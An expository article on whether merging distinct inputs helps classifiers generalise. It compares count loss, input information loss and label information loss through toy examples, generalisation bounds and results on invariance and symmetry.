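# Does merging distinct inputs help a trained classifier generalise, and how is the lost information measured?

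## What it means for a classifier to merge inputs

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A training algorithm picks this function using a sample of labelled inputs. The function generalises if it also labels inputs from outside the sample correctly. Because there are far more possible photographs than labels, a classifier has to give the same label to many different photographs. It merges these photographs, in the sense that anyone who sees only the label can't tell which one went in.

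Researchers disagree about whether losing this information helps a classifier generalise. According to some theories of deep learning, networks generalise because they discard information about their inputs. Yet some networks generalise well while merging almost nothing before the final choice of label. Much of the dispute depends on whether the merging is fixed before training or learned from the data, and on whether the merged inputs share a label.

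A toy case makes the vocabulary concrete. Let the possible inputs be the whole numbers from 0 to 7, all equally likely. The correct label is 1 when the input is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. Consider three functions of the input:

- Function A outputs whether the input is at least 4.
- Function B outputs whether the input is odd.
- Function C outputs the input itself.

A cell is the set of all inputs that a function sends to one output value, also called a preimage or a fibre. Function A has two cells, {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6, 7}. Function B also has two, {0, 2, 4, 6} and {1, 3, 5, 7}. Function C has eight cells with one input in each, so it merges nothing and is called injective. A and B merge inputs equally if we count cells, but the inputs in each cell of A all share a label, while each cell of B holds two inputs labelled 0 and two labelled 1.

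### Where merging can happen

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, called the layer's activations. The last layer gives one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network's label is the class with the highest probability. Two inputs can therefore merge at the label, at the vector of class probabilities, or at the activations of a hidden layer, which is any layer before the last. The part of the network up to a chosen layer is called the encoder, and its output is the input's representation. If two inputs have the same activations at some layer, and no connection bypasses that layer, everything computed afterwards is the same for both, so later layers can merge more inputs with them but cannot separate the two.

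An image classifier must merge inputs at the label, because there are far more possible images than labels. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels, so there are 2^24,576 possible images. A classifier sorts them into at most ten cells, each containing all the images that get the same label. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines a classifier as a function from all possible instances to labels, so the cells also contain images that nobody has ever taken.

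The class probabilities are another matter. Two photographs that both get the label "cat" may have cat probabilities of 0.91 and 0.87, and then they have merged at the label only. Ten real numbers can take unlimited combinations of values, so counting forces no merging here. (A computer that stores them as ten 32-bit numbers has at most 2 to the power 320 combinations, so it must merge some of the possible pixel patterns. It need not merge any two images in an actual data set.)

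An early experiment suggests how much of an image the class probabilities can retain. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained networks to reconstruct input images from the activations of AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The networks recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. The reconstructions were blurry, as expected, because each network is trained to predict the average of all natural images that could have produced the given vector. Some of the detail may also come from what the network learned about photographs in general, since in a companion test it often coloured grass and sky correctly from features computed on greyscale images. But it could not have determined where the apple was in the frame from the label "apple" alone.

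Whether a hidden layer merges inputs depends on its design. Many networks use ReLU, which merges all negative numbers by replacing them with zero. But a layer that computes both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) merges nothing, because subtracting the second output from the first gives x back. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) treats the general case of a layer with n inputs and random weights. Such a layer is injective, meaning it merges no inputs, exactly when at least n of its neurons are active in every direction of the input space. Where fewer are active, the input can change slightly in some direction without changing any output.

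Language models are also classifiers, since at each step they assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a finite vocabulary. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, the usual kind of language model, almost surely give distinct prompts distinct hidden states at the last token. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different states. With probability one, randomly chosen starting weights therefore fall outside the set where the distance is zero, and they stay outside it after any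 finite number of ordinary training steps.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU. Mergers can also result from coarse rounding or from deliberately chosen weights, such as those that give two vocabulary items the same internal vector. However, Nikolaou and colleagues found no mergers in billions of comparisons on six real models. The same network can therefore assign one label to a vast number of prompts while keeping them all distinct one step earlier.

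Where no theorem applies, we have to test whether a network merges inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that 1,280,000 randomly sampled inputs to a small trained network all produced different hidden states, though some of the states were close together. Sampling can reveal a merger, but it can't rule one out among untested inputs.

### Training error, test error and the gap between them

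A classifier's training error is the fraction of the training sample that it labels wrongly. Its error on new data, which is what matters in use, is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same source. Researchers can't compute that probability directly, so they estimate it with the test error, the fraction of mistakes on labelled examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error.

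A classifier can have a small gap and still be useless. Suppose it answers "cat" to every image in CIFAR-10. The ten classes are equally common in the training and test images, so the classifier is wrong on 90% of both and its gap is zero. It also has just one cell, so it merges as much as any function can.

The result does not depend on that data set being balanced. Hardt and Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), consider a classifier chosen without looking at the sample. Its training error is an ordinary sample average, and with probability at least 1 − δ the generalisation gap is no larger than √(log(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about half a percentage point, however bad the classifier is. The calculation no longer applies once the training data has influenced the choice of classifier.

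*Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network, whose gap between training and test error is small even though its test error can be very large. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the gap doesn't measure how good either error is in absolute terms. So even if merging shrinks the gap, we can conclude that it makes a better classifier only if the training error also stays low.

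The literature uses "generalisation error" in two senses. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* uses it for the error on unseen data, while Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, uses it for the size of the gap between that error and the training error.

### How much an output reveals

Counting cells treats all merging alike. Information theory offers finer measures, and the toy case is enough to show how they work.

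Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values of X. Eight equally likely inputs have an entropy of 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one. The label in the toy case is 1 for half of the inputs, so its entropy is 1 bit. Unequal odds lower the entropy, so a coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of about 0.81 bits.

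Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one quantity once another is known. Whether or not function A outputs "at least 4", four equally likely inputs remain, so the conditional entropy of the input given A's output is 2 bits. It is also 2 bits given B's output, and zero given C's. *Information Loss in Static Nonlinearities* (2011) uses conditional entropy to measure the information a function loses, which is one of several measures in use.

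Mutual information measures how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the input: I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T). For function A, this is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The same subtraction works for the label. A's output determines the label, so it provides the label's full 1 bit of information. B's output provides none, because knowing only that the input is odd still leaves two possible inputs with each label.

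| Function | Cells | Bits about the input | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (at least 4?) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B (odd?) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C (the input itself) | 8 | 3 | 1 |

A and B differ only in the last column. According to Qi, a function can merge inputs without losing information about the label if those inputs all have the same label probabilities. In the toy case, and in many real tasks, each input has exactly one correct label, so merged inputs only need to share that label. The more general condition matters when human labellers disagree about an image.

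The last tool is the data processing inequality, the rule that processing cannot add information. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, apply it to a classifier by writing the quantities as a chain: true label, input, hidden layer, prediction. Each quantity depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it, so the hidden layer can carry no more information about the label than the input does, and the prediction no more than the hidden layer. If the hidden layer computes function B, it carries 0 bits about the label, and no later layer, however large, can do better than guess. If it computes C instead, a later layer can still work out A from it. The information about the input then falls from 3 bits to 1, but the 1 bit about the label remains.

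The rule also implies that merging inputs cannot add information about the label. If merging helps a classifier, it must do so by making it easier to learn from a limited sample.

### Two networks with the same number of cells

Suppose we train two copies of one network in the same way on the same images in ten classes. The first copy gets the true labels, and the second gets labels drawn at random from the same ten. Suppose also that both copies fit their training data perfectly. All ten labels occur in both training sets and each network reproduces them, so each network divides its inputs into exactly ten cells at the label level, even though only the first has learned anything that could help with a new image.

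Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran this experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. On CIFAR-10, they used a small version of Inception, an image network, with about 1.65 million adjustable weights for 50,000 training images. They switched off the usual measures against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights. The network reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones, about what guessing gives with ten classes. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore roughly 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Training on random labels needed no change to the learning-rate schedule and took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network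 fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test images.

A quantity that has the same value for both networks cannot explain why only one of them generalises. Zhang and colleagues used this reasoning against several classical measures of how flexible a type of network is, since both runs used the same type. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if training could reach only a simple set of functions, the network trained on random labels should have made training errors, but it did not. The number of cells at the label level cannot explain the difference either, since it is ten in both runs.

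The two networks may well merge different numbers of inputs in their hidden layers. The random-label network does more than memorise the label of each training image. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels also learned properties of the images themselves. When these networks were then trained on a new task, the earlier training sometimes helped, but it sometimes hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

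The eight inputs are enough to repeat the experiment by hand. The training sample is 0, 3, 5 and 6, with true labels 0, 0, 1 and 1, and function A fits them. If coin tosses replace those labels with 0, 1, 1 and 0, function B fits the new ones. Both functions have two cells of four inputs, and both carry one bit about the input. On the remaining inputs, 1, 2, 4 and 7, function A gets all four true labels right and function B gets two.

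## Three ways to define the information lost

Functions A and B have equally many cells, so describing what a function loses takes more than counting them. Write X for the input, W for the function's output and Y for the correct label. The literature contains three main definitions of the loss:

- Count loss is the number of possible inputs minus the number of distinct outputs.
- Input information loss is H(X | W), the conditional entropy of the input given the output, in bits.
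- Label information loss is I(X; Y) − I(W; Y), the information about the label that the input carries and the output does not.

Adding a fourth function to the toy case shows how the definitions differ. Function D outputs the remainder after dividing the input by 4, so its cells are {0, 4}, {1, 5}, {2, 6} and {3, 7}.

| Function | Count loss | Input information loss (bits) | Label information loss (bits) |
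|---|---|---|---|
| A (at least 4?) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| B (odd?) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| C (the input itself) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (remainder after division by 4) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A and B each turn eight inputs into two outputs, so each has a count loss of 6. For A, B and C, the values in the other two columns come from subtracting the amounts in the earlier table from the input's 3 bits and the label's 1 bit. D merges fewer inputs than A and loses less information about them, but each of its cells holds one input labelled 0 and one labelled 1, so its output, like B's, doesn't help predict the label.

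### Rare inputs and the count

Qi defines count loss for a finite set of inputs. The definition uses no probabilities, so it is simple to state, and a merger counts the same however rarely the merged inputs occur.

Suppose a function merges two inputs that each have probability 0.001 and keeps all the others apart. Its count loss is 1. The merged output occurs with probability 0.002 and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which of the two equally likely inputs produced it. Every other output identifies its input, so the input information loss averages 0.002 × 1 = 0.002 bits. If the two merged inputs had probability 0.25 each, the count loss would still be 1, but the input information loss would be 0.5 bits.

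The two measures can rank functions in opposite orders. Merging a hundred inputs of probability 0.00001 each into one cell gives a count loss of 99 and an input information loss of 0.001 × log₂ 100, or about 0.007 bits. Merging the two common inputs gives a count loss of 1 and an input information loss of 0.5 bits.

Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, discuss a function that sends both a and b to c. If a and b are equally likely, the function loses one bit. In the extreme case where a has probability 1 and b has probability 0, it loses nothing, because anyone who sees c knows the input was a.

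For a function with finitely many inputs, input information loss equals H(X) − H(W), the drop in entropy from the input X to the output W. Baez and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, this is the only measure with three properties. First, when functions are applied in succession, their losses add. Second, if a coin toss decides which of two functions to apply, the loss is the average of their two losses, weighted by the coin's probabilities. Third, a small change in the probabilities changes the loss only slightly.

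Count loss lacks the coin-toss property. If a fair coin toss chooses between A and C, and the result is recorded with both the input and the output, the input information loss is 1 bit, the average of 2 and 0. But the count loss is 6, not the average of 3, because there are 16 combinations of coin and input and 10 of coin and output.

Count loss isn't a measure of information in the usual sense, but it can still be useful. A theory of learning may need to include the number of separate outputs, which is why Qi uses count loss in a bound on the generalisation gap.

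### Label information loss as an average divergence

Label information loss can also be written in a form that shows how much each merger contributes. This form uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)], which measures how far a probability distribution q is from another distribution p. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

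Let w(x) be the output for input x. Both mutual informations are then averages over inputs:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | x) log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y)]

I(W; Y) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | x) log₂ [p(y | w(x)) / p(y)]

The second line would normally be an average over outputs. We can write it over inputs because the probability of an output occurring with a label is the sum of the probabilities for the inputs in that output's cell. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels p(y):

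I(X; Y) − I(W; Y) = Σ p(x) D( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | w(x)) )

The label information loss equals the average divergence between the label distribution given the input and the label distribution given the output. *Proceedings of Workshop AEW10* (2017) contains the same identity, and Qi defines the loss as this average divergence.

The input 5 always has label 1, but given only function B's output, "odd", the label is 1 with probability one half. The divergence is log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. The other seven inputs give the same value, so the average is 1 bit, which matches the table.

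Most mergers of uncertain inputs fall between the extremes. Suppose two equally common photographs each show either a cat or a dog, with cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. After merging them, the best available cat probability is 0.8. The original label distributions diverge from the merged one by about 0.053 and 0.041 bits, an average of 0.047. If each photograph has probability 0.001, the merger loses 0.002 × 0.047, or about 0.0001 bits of information about the label. If one photograph were certainly of a cat and the other certainly of a dog, the loss would be 0.002 bits. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for f-Divergences* (2019) rewrites the loss from merging two inputs as a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares their label distributions and accounts for how common each input is.

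Geiger and Kubin (2012) call the same quantity "relevant information loss" in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*, and credit Plumbley with an earlier definition. They show that it never exceeds the input information loss. The difference between the two is H(X | W, Y), the uncertainty about the input for someone who knows both the output and the label. A loses 2 bits, all of this harmless kind. B also loses 2 bits, but 1 is about the label. The other is harmless, because someone who knows that the input is odd and has label 1 must still choose between 5 and 7. D loses only 1 bit, but it is about the label.

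Geiger and Kubin describe signal enhancement, such as removing noise from a recording, as losing as much irrelevant information as possible while limiting the loss of relevant information. They also describe an algorithm that does this. It starts with every input in its own cell and repeatedly merges the two cells whose merger loses the least information about the label, until the next merger would lose too much. The algorithm needs the label probabilities for each input, but training provides only a sample from which to estimate them.

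Tegmark and Wu (2019), in *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks*, proved that the exact list of class probabilities for an input keeps all its information about the label. The list merges exactly those inputs that have identical class probabilities, and by the divergence formula, any further merging of inputs that actually occur loses label information. When the only classes are cat and dog, a photograph reduces to one number, the probability that it shows a cat. A trained network only approximates the true probabilities, so its output may lose some label information.

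A loss of zero does not guarantee correct predictions. A function that outputs 0 when the input is at least 4, and 1 otherwise, has the same cells as A and loses no label information, but if its output is taken as the predicted label, it is wrong for all eight inputs.

### Continuous inputs and infinite loss

Geiger and Kubin (2013), in *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems*, developed a theory of the information lost by functions that involve no randomness. They measure the loss as H(X | W) and use the sizes of the cells to bound it. If a cell contains k inputs, the uncertainty within it is at most log₂ k bits, and it reaches that limit when the inputs are equally likely. The loss is therefore at most the average of log₂ k over the outputs, which is no more than log₂ of the largest cell's size. For A the bound is exact, since log₂ 4 = 2. For the function that merges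 two rare inputs, the largest cell gives a bound of 1 bit, but averaging over the outputs gives the true loss of 0.002 bits.

The bound also applies to many functions of continuous inputs, where count loss makes no sense because there are infinitely many inputs and outputs. For example, squaring a number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero loses exactly 1 bit, the sign, because each cell holds a number and its negative, which are equally likely.

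*On the Information Loss in Memoryless Systems* (Geiger and Kubin, 2011) gives an example of a function that loses half a bit on average. Its inputs are two numbers drawn uniformly from the same interval. The function keeps the first number and replaces the second with its distance from the first. Half of the time, the second number could have been on either side of the first, so 1 bit is lost. Otherwise, only one of the two candidates lies within the interval, so nothing is lost.

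Input information loss is infinite if the input is continuous and some single output has a positive probability. For example, rounding down turns every number from 3 up to but not including 4 into 3, and identifying the original number would take infinitely many binary digits, each of which adds a bit. ReLU also loses infinite information when its input can be negative, because it turns all negative numbers into zero. The same is true of any classifier that outputs a class label, so input information loss can't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one when inputs are continuous. Label information loss stays finite because it can't exceed the entropy of the label, which is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, for ten classes.

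In *Relative Information Loss*, Geiger and Kubin (2012) compare functions with infinite loss by the fraction of information each one loses. They round the input to a grid, divide the entropy of the rounded input given the output by its total entropy, and take the limit as the grid becomes finer. Rényi's information dimension is the number of bits of entropy that each extra binary digit of precision adds. A continuously distributed list of N numbers has dimension N, and a quantity with finitely many values has dimension 0. The fraction lost is the average dimension of the input among inputs that share an output, divided by the dimension of the input overall.

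| Function of a continuous input | Input information loss | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|
| Square a number that is symmetric around zero | 1 bit | 0 |
| Apply ReLU to the same number | infinite | 1/2 |
| Keep 3 numbers out of 10 | infinite | 7/10 |
| Round to a finite set of values | infinite | 1 |

The fractional loss from rounding is 100% however fine the grid, even though the output may still carry a great deal of information. When a function drops seven numbers out of ten, the fraction is the same whether or not those seven correlate strongly with the three it keeps. The fractional loss is also always 100% for a class label, so this measure does not help to compare classifiers at the label either.

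Qi and Geiger and Kubin use the same two terms for different quantities. Geiger and Kubin call this fraction, which doesn't involve labels, "relative information loss", but Qi uses that term for label information loss. "Absolute information loss" means H(X | W) for Geiger and Kubin and count loss for Qi.

### The choice of inputs

The number of digital images is finite, so count loss and input information loss are both finite, but their values depend on which images we include. A classifier that uses all ten labels has a count loss of 2^24,576 − 10 over all 2^24,576 possible CIFAR-10 images, and 9,990 over the 10,000 test images. The larger figure comes mostly from pixel patterns that look like random noise and that no camera will ever produce.

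Input information loss changes too. If we treat the 10,000 test images as equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, and no function can lose more than that on this set. The same limit applies to the entropy we can measure in an output. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) shows this with 1,000 random lists of zeros and ones. The true entropy grows in proportion to their length, but the estimate starts to fall below it at a length of about 8 and levels off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

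A loss of label information can also go unnoticed on a small set of inputs. Among the inputs 0, 2, 5 and 7, both even numbers have label 0 and both odd numbers have label 1, so function B loses no label information on these four, though it loses the full bit on all eight. Anyone who reports a label information loss needs to say whether it refers to the training sample or to the source of the data.

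### The choice of rounding

A count also depends on when we treat two outputs as equal. If we report ten class probabilities in steps of 0.1, keeping their sum at 1, there are 92,378 possible outputs. In steps of 0.01, there are about 4.3 trillion. Without rounding, every input in a data set may have a different output.

Rounding the outputs can raise a single network's count loss from zero to almost the maximum. For example, a network might give its top class a probability above 0.95 on all 10,000 test images, with each of the ten classes on top at least once. If its unrounded outputs all differ, its count loss is 0. Rounding to the nearest tenth turns every output into a 1 and nine 0s, which leaves only ten distinct outputs and a count loss of 9,990.

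Label information loss is much less sensitive. Suppose the only labels are "cat" and "dog", the probabilities are accurate, and half the images that round to "cat" have a cat probability of 0.96 while the other half have a probability of 1. Merging them loses about 0.02 bits per image. Tegmark and Wu proved for two classes, under mild smoothness conditions, that narrow enough bins make this loss as small as we like.

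Rounding is also a crude test of whether two outputs are close. Probabilities of 0.449 and 0.451 round to different tenths, while 0.451 and 0.549 round to the same one. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) points out that if the bins are wider than the spacing between clusters of outputs, most of the data falls into one bin, and the measured information about the input and the label drops to nearly zero. According to *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), when hidden layers have strictly increasing activation functions, their true information about the input is either infinite or constant, so binned measurements of it can change when the true value does not.

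*Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids an arbitrary grid by studying networks that compute with low-precision numbers. The network's own number format then determines which activations are equal, and the information on a given data set can be calculated exactly.

### Distinct outputs on a test set

If we fix the inputs and the rounding, and every test input gets a different output, the count loss on the test set is 0, but untested inputs may still merge. For example, Function D gives four different outputs for the test inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, but merges each of them with an untested input that has the other label.

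With images, the gap between the test set and the domain is far wider. A function might have a trillion possible outputs, all equally likely for images from the same source as the test set. A test set of 10,000 images has about 50 million pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-trillion chance of sharing an output, so the chance that the function merges any of them is about 1 in 20,000. Yet across all 2^24,576 possible images, the function merges an average of more than 2^24,536 into each output.

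## Why merging chosen before training reduces the gap

The case for merging is strongest when the cells are fixed before anyone looks at the training data. Suppose someone sorts all possible inputs into k cells and then draws n training examples. The learner chooses only a label of 0 or 1 for each cell, so it has few ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. This limits its generalisation gap.

The argument extends a limit that holds for a single classifier chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, that classifier's gap exceeds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) with probability at most δ.

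Training picks a classifier after seeing the sample, so it tends to pick one whose training error happens to be too low. But k cells and two labels allow only 2^k classifiers, and whoever fixed the cells also fixed this list. We can allow each classifier on it a failure probability of δ/2^k. The probability that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum, which is δ. This step is called the union bound. With δ/2^k in place of δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds for all 2^k classifiers at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

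gap ≤ √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves the same limit for any finite list of M classifiers, with ln M in place of k ln 2. It applies to whichever classifier training picks, by whatever method. For δ = 0.05 the limits are:

| Cells | Limit with 1,000 examples | Limit with 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
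| 100 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | above 1 | 0.19 |

A limit above 1 is uninformative, because no error rate exceeds 1. The sample has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of cells, so 1,000 cells need about 70,000 examples to reach a limit of 0.07, which ten cells reach with 1,000 examples.

These are worst-case figures. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely cells, each with one correct label, and the learner stores the label of every cell it has seen and guesses the rest at random with even odds. After 1,000 examples, about 37% of the cells have not appeared. The learner gets about half of those wrong, so its error on new examples is about 18%, while its training error is zero. The gap is about 0.18, well below the limit of 0.59.

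The cells can come from any of several partitions. A decision tree of depth d sorts inputs by d yes-or-no questions, and its 2^d leaves act as cells. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* divides δ among the depths, giving half to depth 0, a quarter to depth 1 and so on, so that the learner can choose the depth after seeing the data. For eight leaves and 1,000 examples, allowing this choice raises the limit only from about 0.065 to 0.075. The division must be fixed before the sample is seen. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) sets the same condition for its version of the bound, which covers any list of classifiers that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

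### The cost of mixed cells

The limit applies to the gap, not to the error itself. In the eight-input example, functions A and B both have two cells, so with 100 examples the limit is about 0.15 for each. A learner given only B's output ("odd" or "even") can choose from four classifiers: always answer 0, always answer 1, answer 1 for odd inputs only, or answer 1 for even inputs only. Each is wrong on exactly four of the eight inputs. The learner therefore has a small gap but a 50% error, whereas A's cells allow an error of zero.

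Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, give a formula for the error that merging makes unavoidable. The best rule assigns each cell its most probable label, so the minimum error is the total probability of the inputs with any other label. In one of their examples, one cell holds two inputs with different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and all the inputs in the other cell share a label. No rule on these cells can have an error below 0.3, however much data it learns from. They prove the formula for cells that come from a symmetry, but the reasoning works for any cells.

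Whether a coarse partition helps depends on the sample size. The 1,000 equally likely cells from the earlier example can be merged into ten groups of 100, where 90 cells in each group share a label and the other ten have the opposite one. A learner restricted to the ten groups soon reaches an error of 10% and never gets below it. A learner that keeps all 1,000 cells apart has an error of 18% after 1,000 examples, 10% after about 1,600 and 0.3% after 5,000. Merging therefore reduces the error up to about 1,600 examples and increases it after that.

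The same reversal appears in *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026), which is about estimating how quantities vary together. Imposing a symmetry that the data lack adds an error to the estimate that no amount of data removes. The paper calls symmetry "a small-sample device" and warns that a wrong assumption is riskiest when the sample is largest.

### Symmetries as ready-made cells

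The argument is useful only if someone can choose good cells without looking at the training data. Known symmetries are the main practical way to do this. If rotating an image never changes its label, as with a telescope image of a galaxy, the image and all its rotated versions can share a cell. Mathematicians call this set the orbit of the image, and a classifier is invariant if it gives the same output for every image in an orbit. When the symmetry is real, every cell is pure and merging loses no label information.

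Designers can build invariance into a network, for example by averaging its output over all rotated copies of the input. They can also encourage invariance through data augmentation, training the network on transformed copies of the inputs that keep their original labels, but this usually makes the network only approximately invariant.

Suppose the input is ten fair coin tosses and the label depends only on the number of heads. There are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible counts, so merging by count lowers the limit on the gap with 1,000 examples from 0.60 to 0.07. The sequence carries 10 bits and the count about 2.7, so the input information loss is about 7.3 bits. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) use this kind of example to illustrate a theorem that a function merging exactly the inputs that share an orbit under a symmetry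 keeps everything needed for any task with that symmetry. An image compressor they trained on this principle used less than a thousandth of the bits that JPEG uses on ImageNet, without making the images harder to classify.

Counting cells doesn't give a useful limit on the gap for photographs, though. Even if we merge the four quarter-turn rotations of every possible CIFAR-10 image, about 2^24,574 cells remain. Results about images therefore need a further assumption, usually that similar inputs get similar outputs.

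### How much data invariance saves

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers*, make two assumptions of this kind. Moving an input by some distance must move the class scores by no more than that distance, and the correct class must win by a margin of at least γ on every training example. They then cover the space of inputs with balls of radius γ/2. The balls play the part of cells, because a training example settles the label of everything in its ball. With N balls, C classes and n examples, the gap is at most

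√(2 ln 2 · C · N / n) + √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. An invariant classifier needs balls for only one version of each input. If there are T transformations, and the transformed copies lie far enough apart that no ball touches two of them, N falls by a factor of at least T and the first term by at least √T. (The transformations must also not bring different inputs closer together.) For a set of four shapes on a 16-by-16 grid there are 256 possible shifts, so the first term becomes at least 16 times smaller. If the shapes are a cross and a circle and the transformations are quarter turns, the gain is nil, because turning these shapes leaves them as they were.

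Sokolić and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after rotating each digit by an angle chosen at random from a set of two, four or eight. A network with rotation invariance built in always had higher accuracy and a smaller gap than an ordinary one. The ratio of the two gaps roughly followed √T. With many training examples, the ordinary network did better than predicted, possibly because it had learned some of the invariance by itself. On CIFAR-10, penalising differences between the features of an image and its shifted or mirrored copy raised test accuracy from 76.74% to 79.08% with 5,000 training images, but only from 93.65% to 94.50% with 50,000.

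A smaller upper limit doesn't prove a smaller error, since ordinary training might find an invariant solution anyway. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, raise this objection and calculate the exact gain in a simple case. The task is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with equal variance, the true weights respect the symmetry, and each training target includes random noise of variance σ². Elesedy and Zaidi compare the least-squares solution with its average over the symmetry's transformations. For n > d + 1, averaging lowers the expected squared error on new data by

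σ² · a / (n − d − 1)

where a is the number of free weights that the symmetry removes. If the order of ten inputs doesn't matter, all ten weights must be equal, so a = 9. With 111 examples the gain is then 0.09σ². If the only symmetry is that the sign of one input doesn't matter, that input's weight must be zero, so a = 1 and the gain is 0.01σ². Without noise there is no gain at all once n ≥ d, because least squares already finds the true weights. Elesedy and Zaidi call the difference in test error between the two predictors the "generalisation gap", so their theorem is about better predictions and not just a closer match between training and test error.

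Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the analysis to curved functions. Kernel regression predicts a number for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. They assume that the true function is smooth and invariant and that the kernel has the invariance built in. The error beyond the unavoidable noise is then proportional, at worst, to

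(σ² V / n)^(s / (s + d/2))

where s measures the smoothness of the function, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space after each orbit shrinks to a point. A finite symmetry with T transformations divides V by T, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by T. The exponent lies between 1/2 and 1, so a fourfold symmetry cuts this limit on the error to between a half and a quarter. A continuous symmetry, such as rotation through any angle, can lower d as well, and then the error falls faster as the sample grows. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

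| Input | Symmetry | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Set of 5 items | order of the items | 120 times the examples |
| Image of 32 by 32 pixels | shifts that wrap around the edges | 1,024 times the examples |
| Cloud of m points in space | order, position and rotation | m! times the examples, and 6 fewer dimensions |

*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), an earlier paper, shows that the gain approaches the number of transformations only as the sample grows, so it may be smaller for small samples. The figures also compare an invariant method with one that has no invariance. We shouldn't expect a convolutional network to need a thousand times fewer images, because its design already makes it partly invariant to shifts, and networks behave like kernel methods only under certain conditions.

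### A covering number for the sample

These theorems require knowing how a transformation acts on the whole input space. Zhu, An and Huang (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, measure its effect on the training sample instead. They define a distance between images that ignores the chosen transformations, so an image and a transformed version of it are at distance zero. The sample covering number is the size of the smallest subset of the training images such that every training image is within distance ε of some member of the subset. If a sample consists of 250 objects, each photographed at four angles, and the transformations are rotations through any angle, the covering number at ε = 0 is at most 250 rather than 1,000.

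Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of classifiers can match random labels on the sample, and a lower value gives a tighter limit on the gap. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for classifiers with outputs between −B and B, it is at most 24B√(N/n), where N is the sample covering number at ε = 0. But no CIFAR-10 image is a rotated version of another, so for rotations N equals n and the bound is useless. A second theorem allows ε above zero, assuming that outputs change gradually as inputs change.

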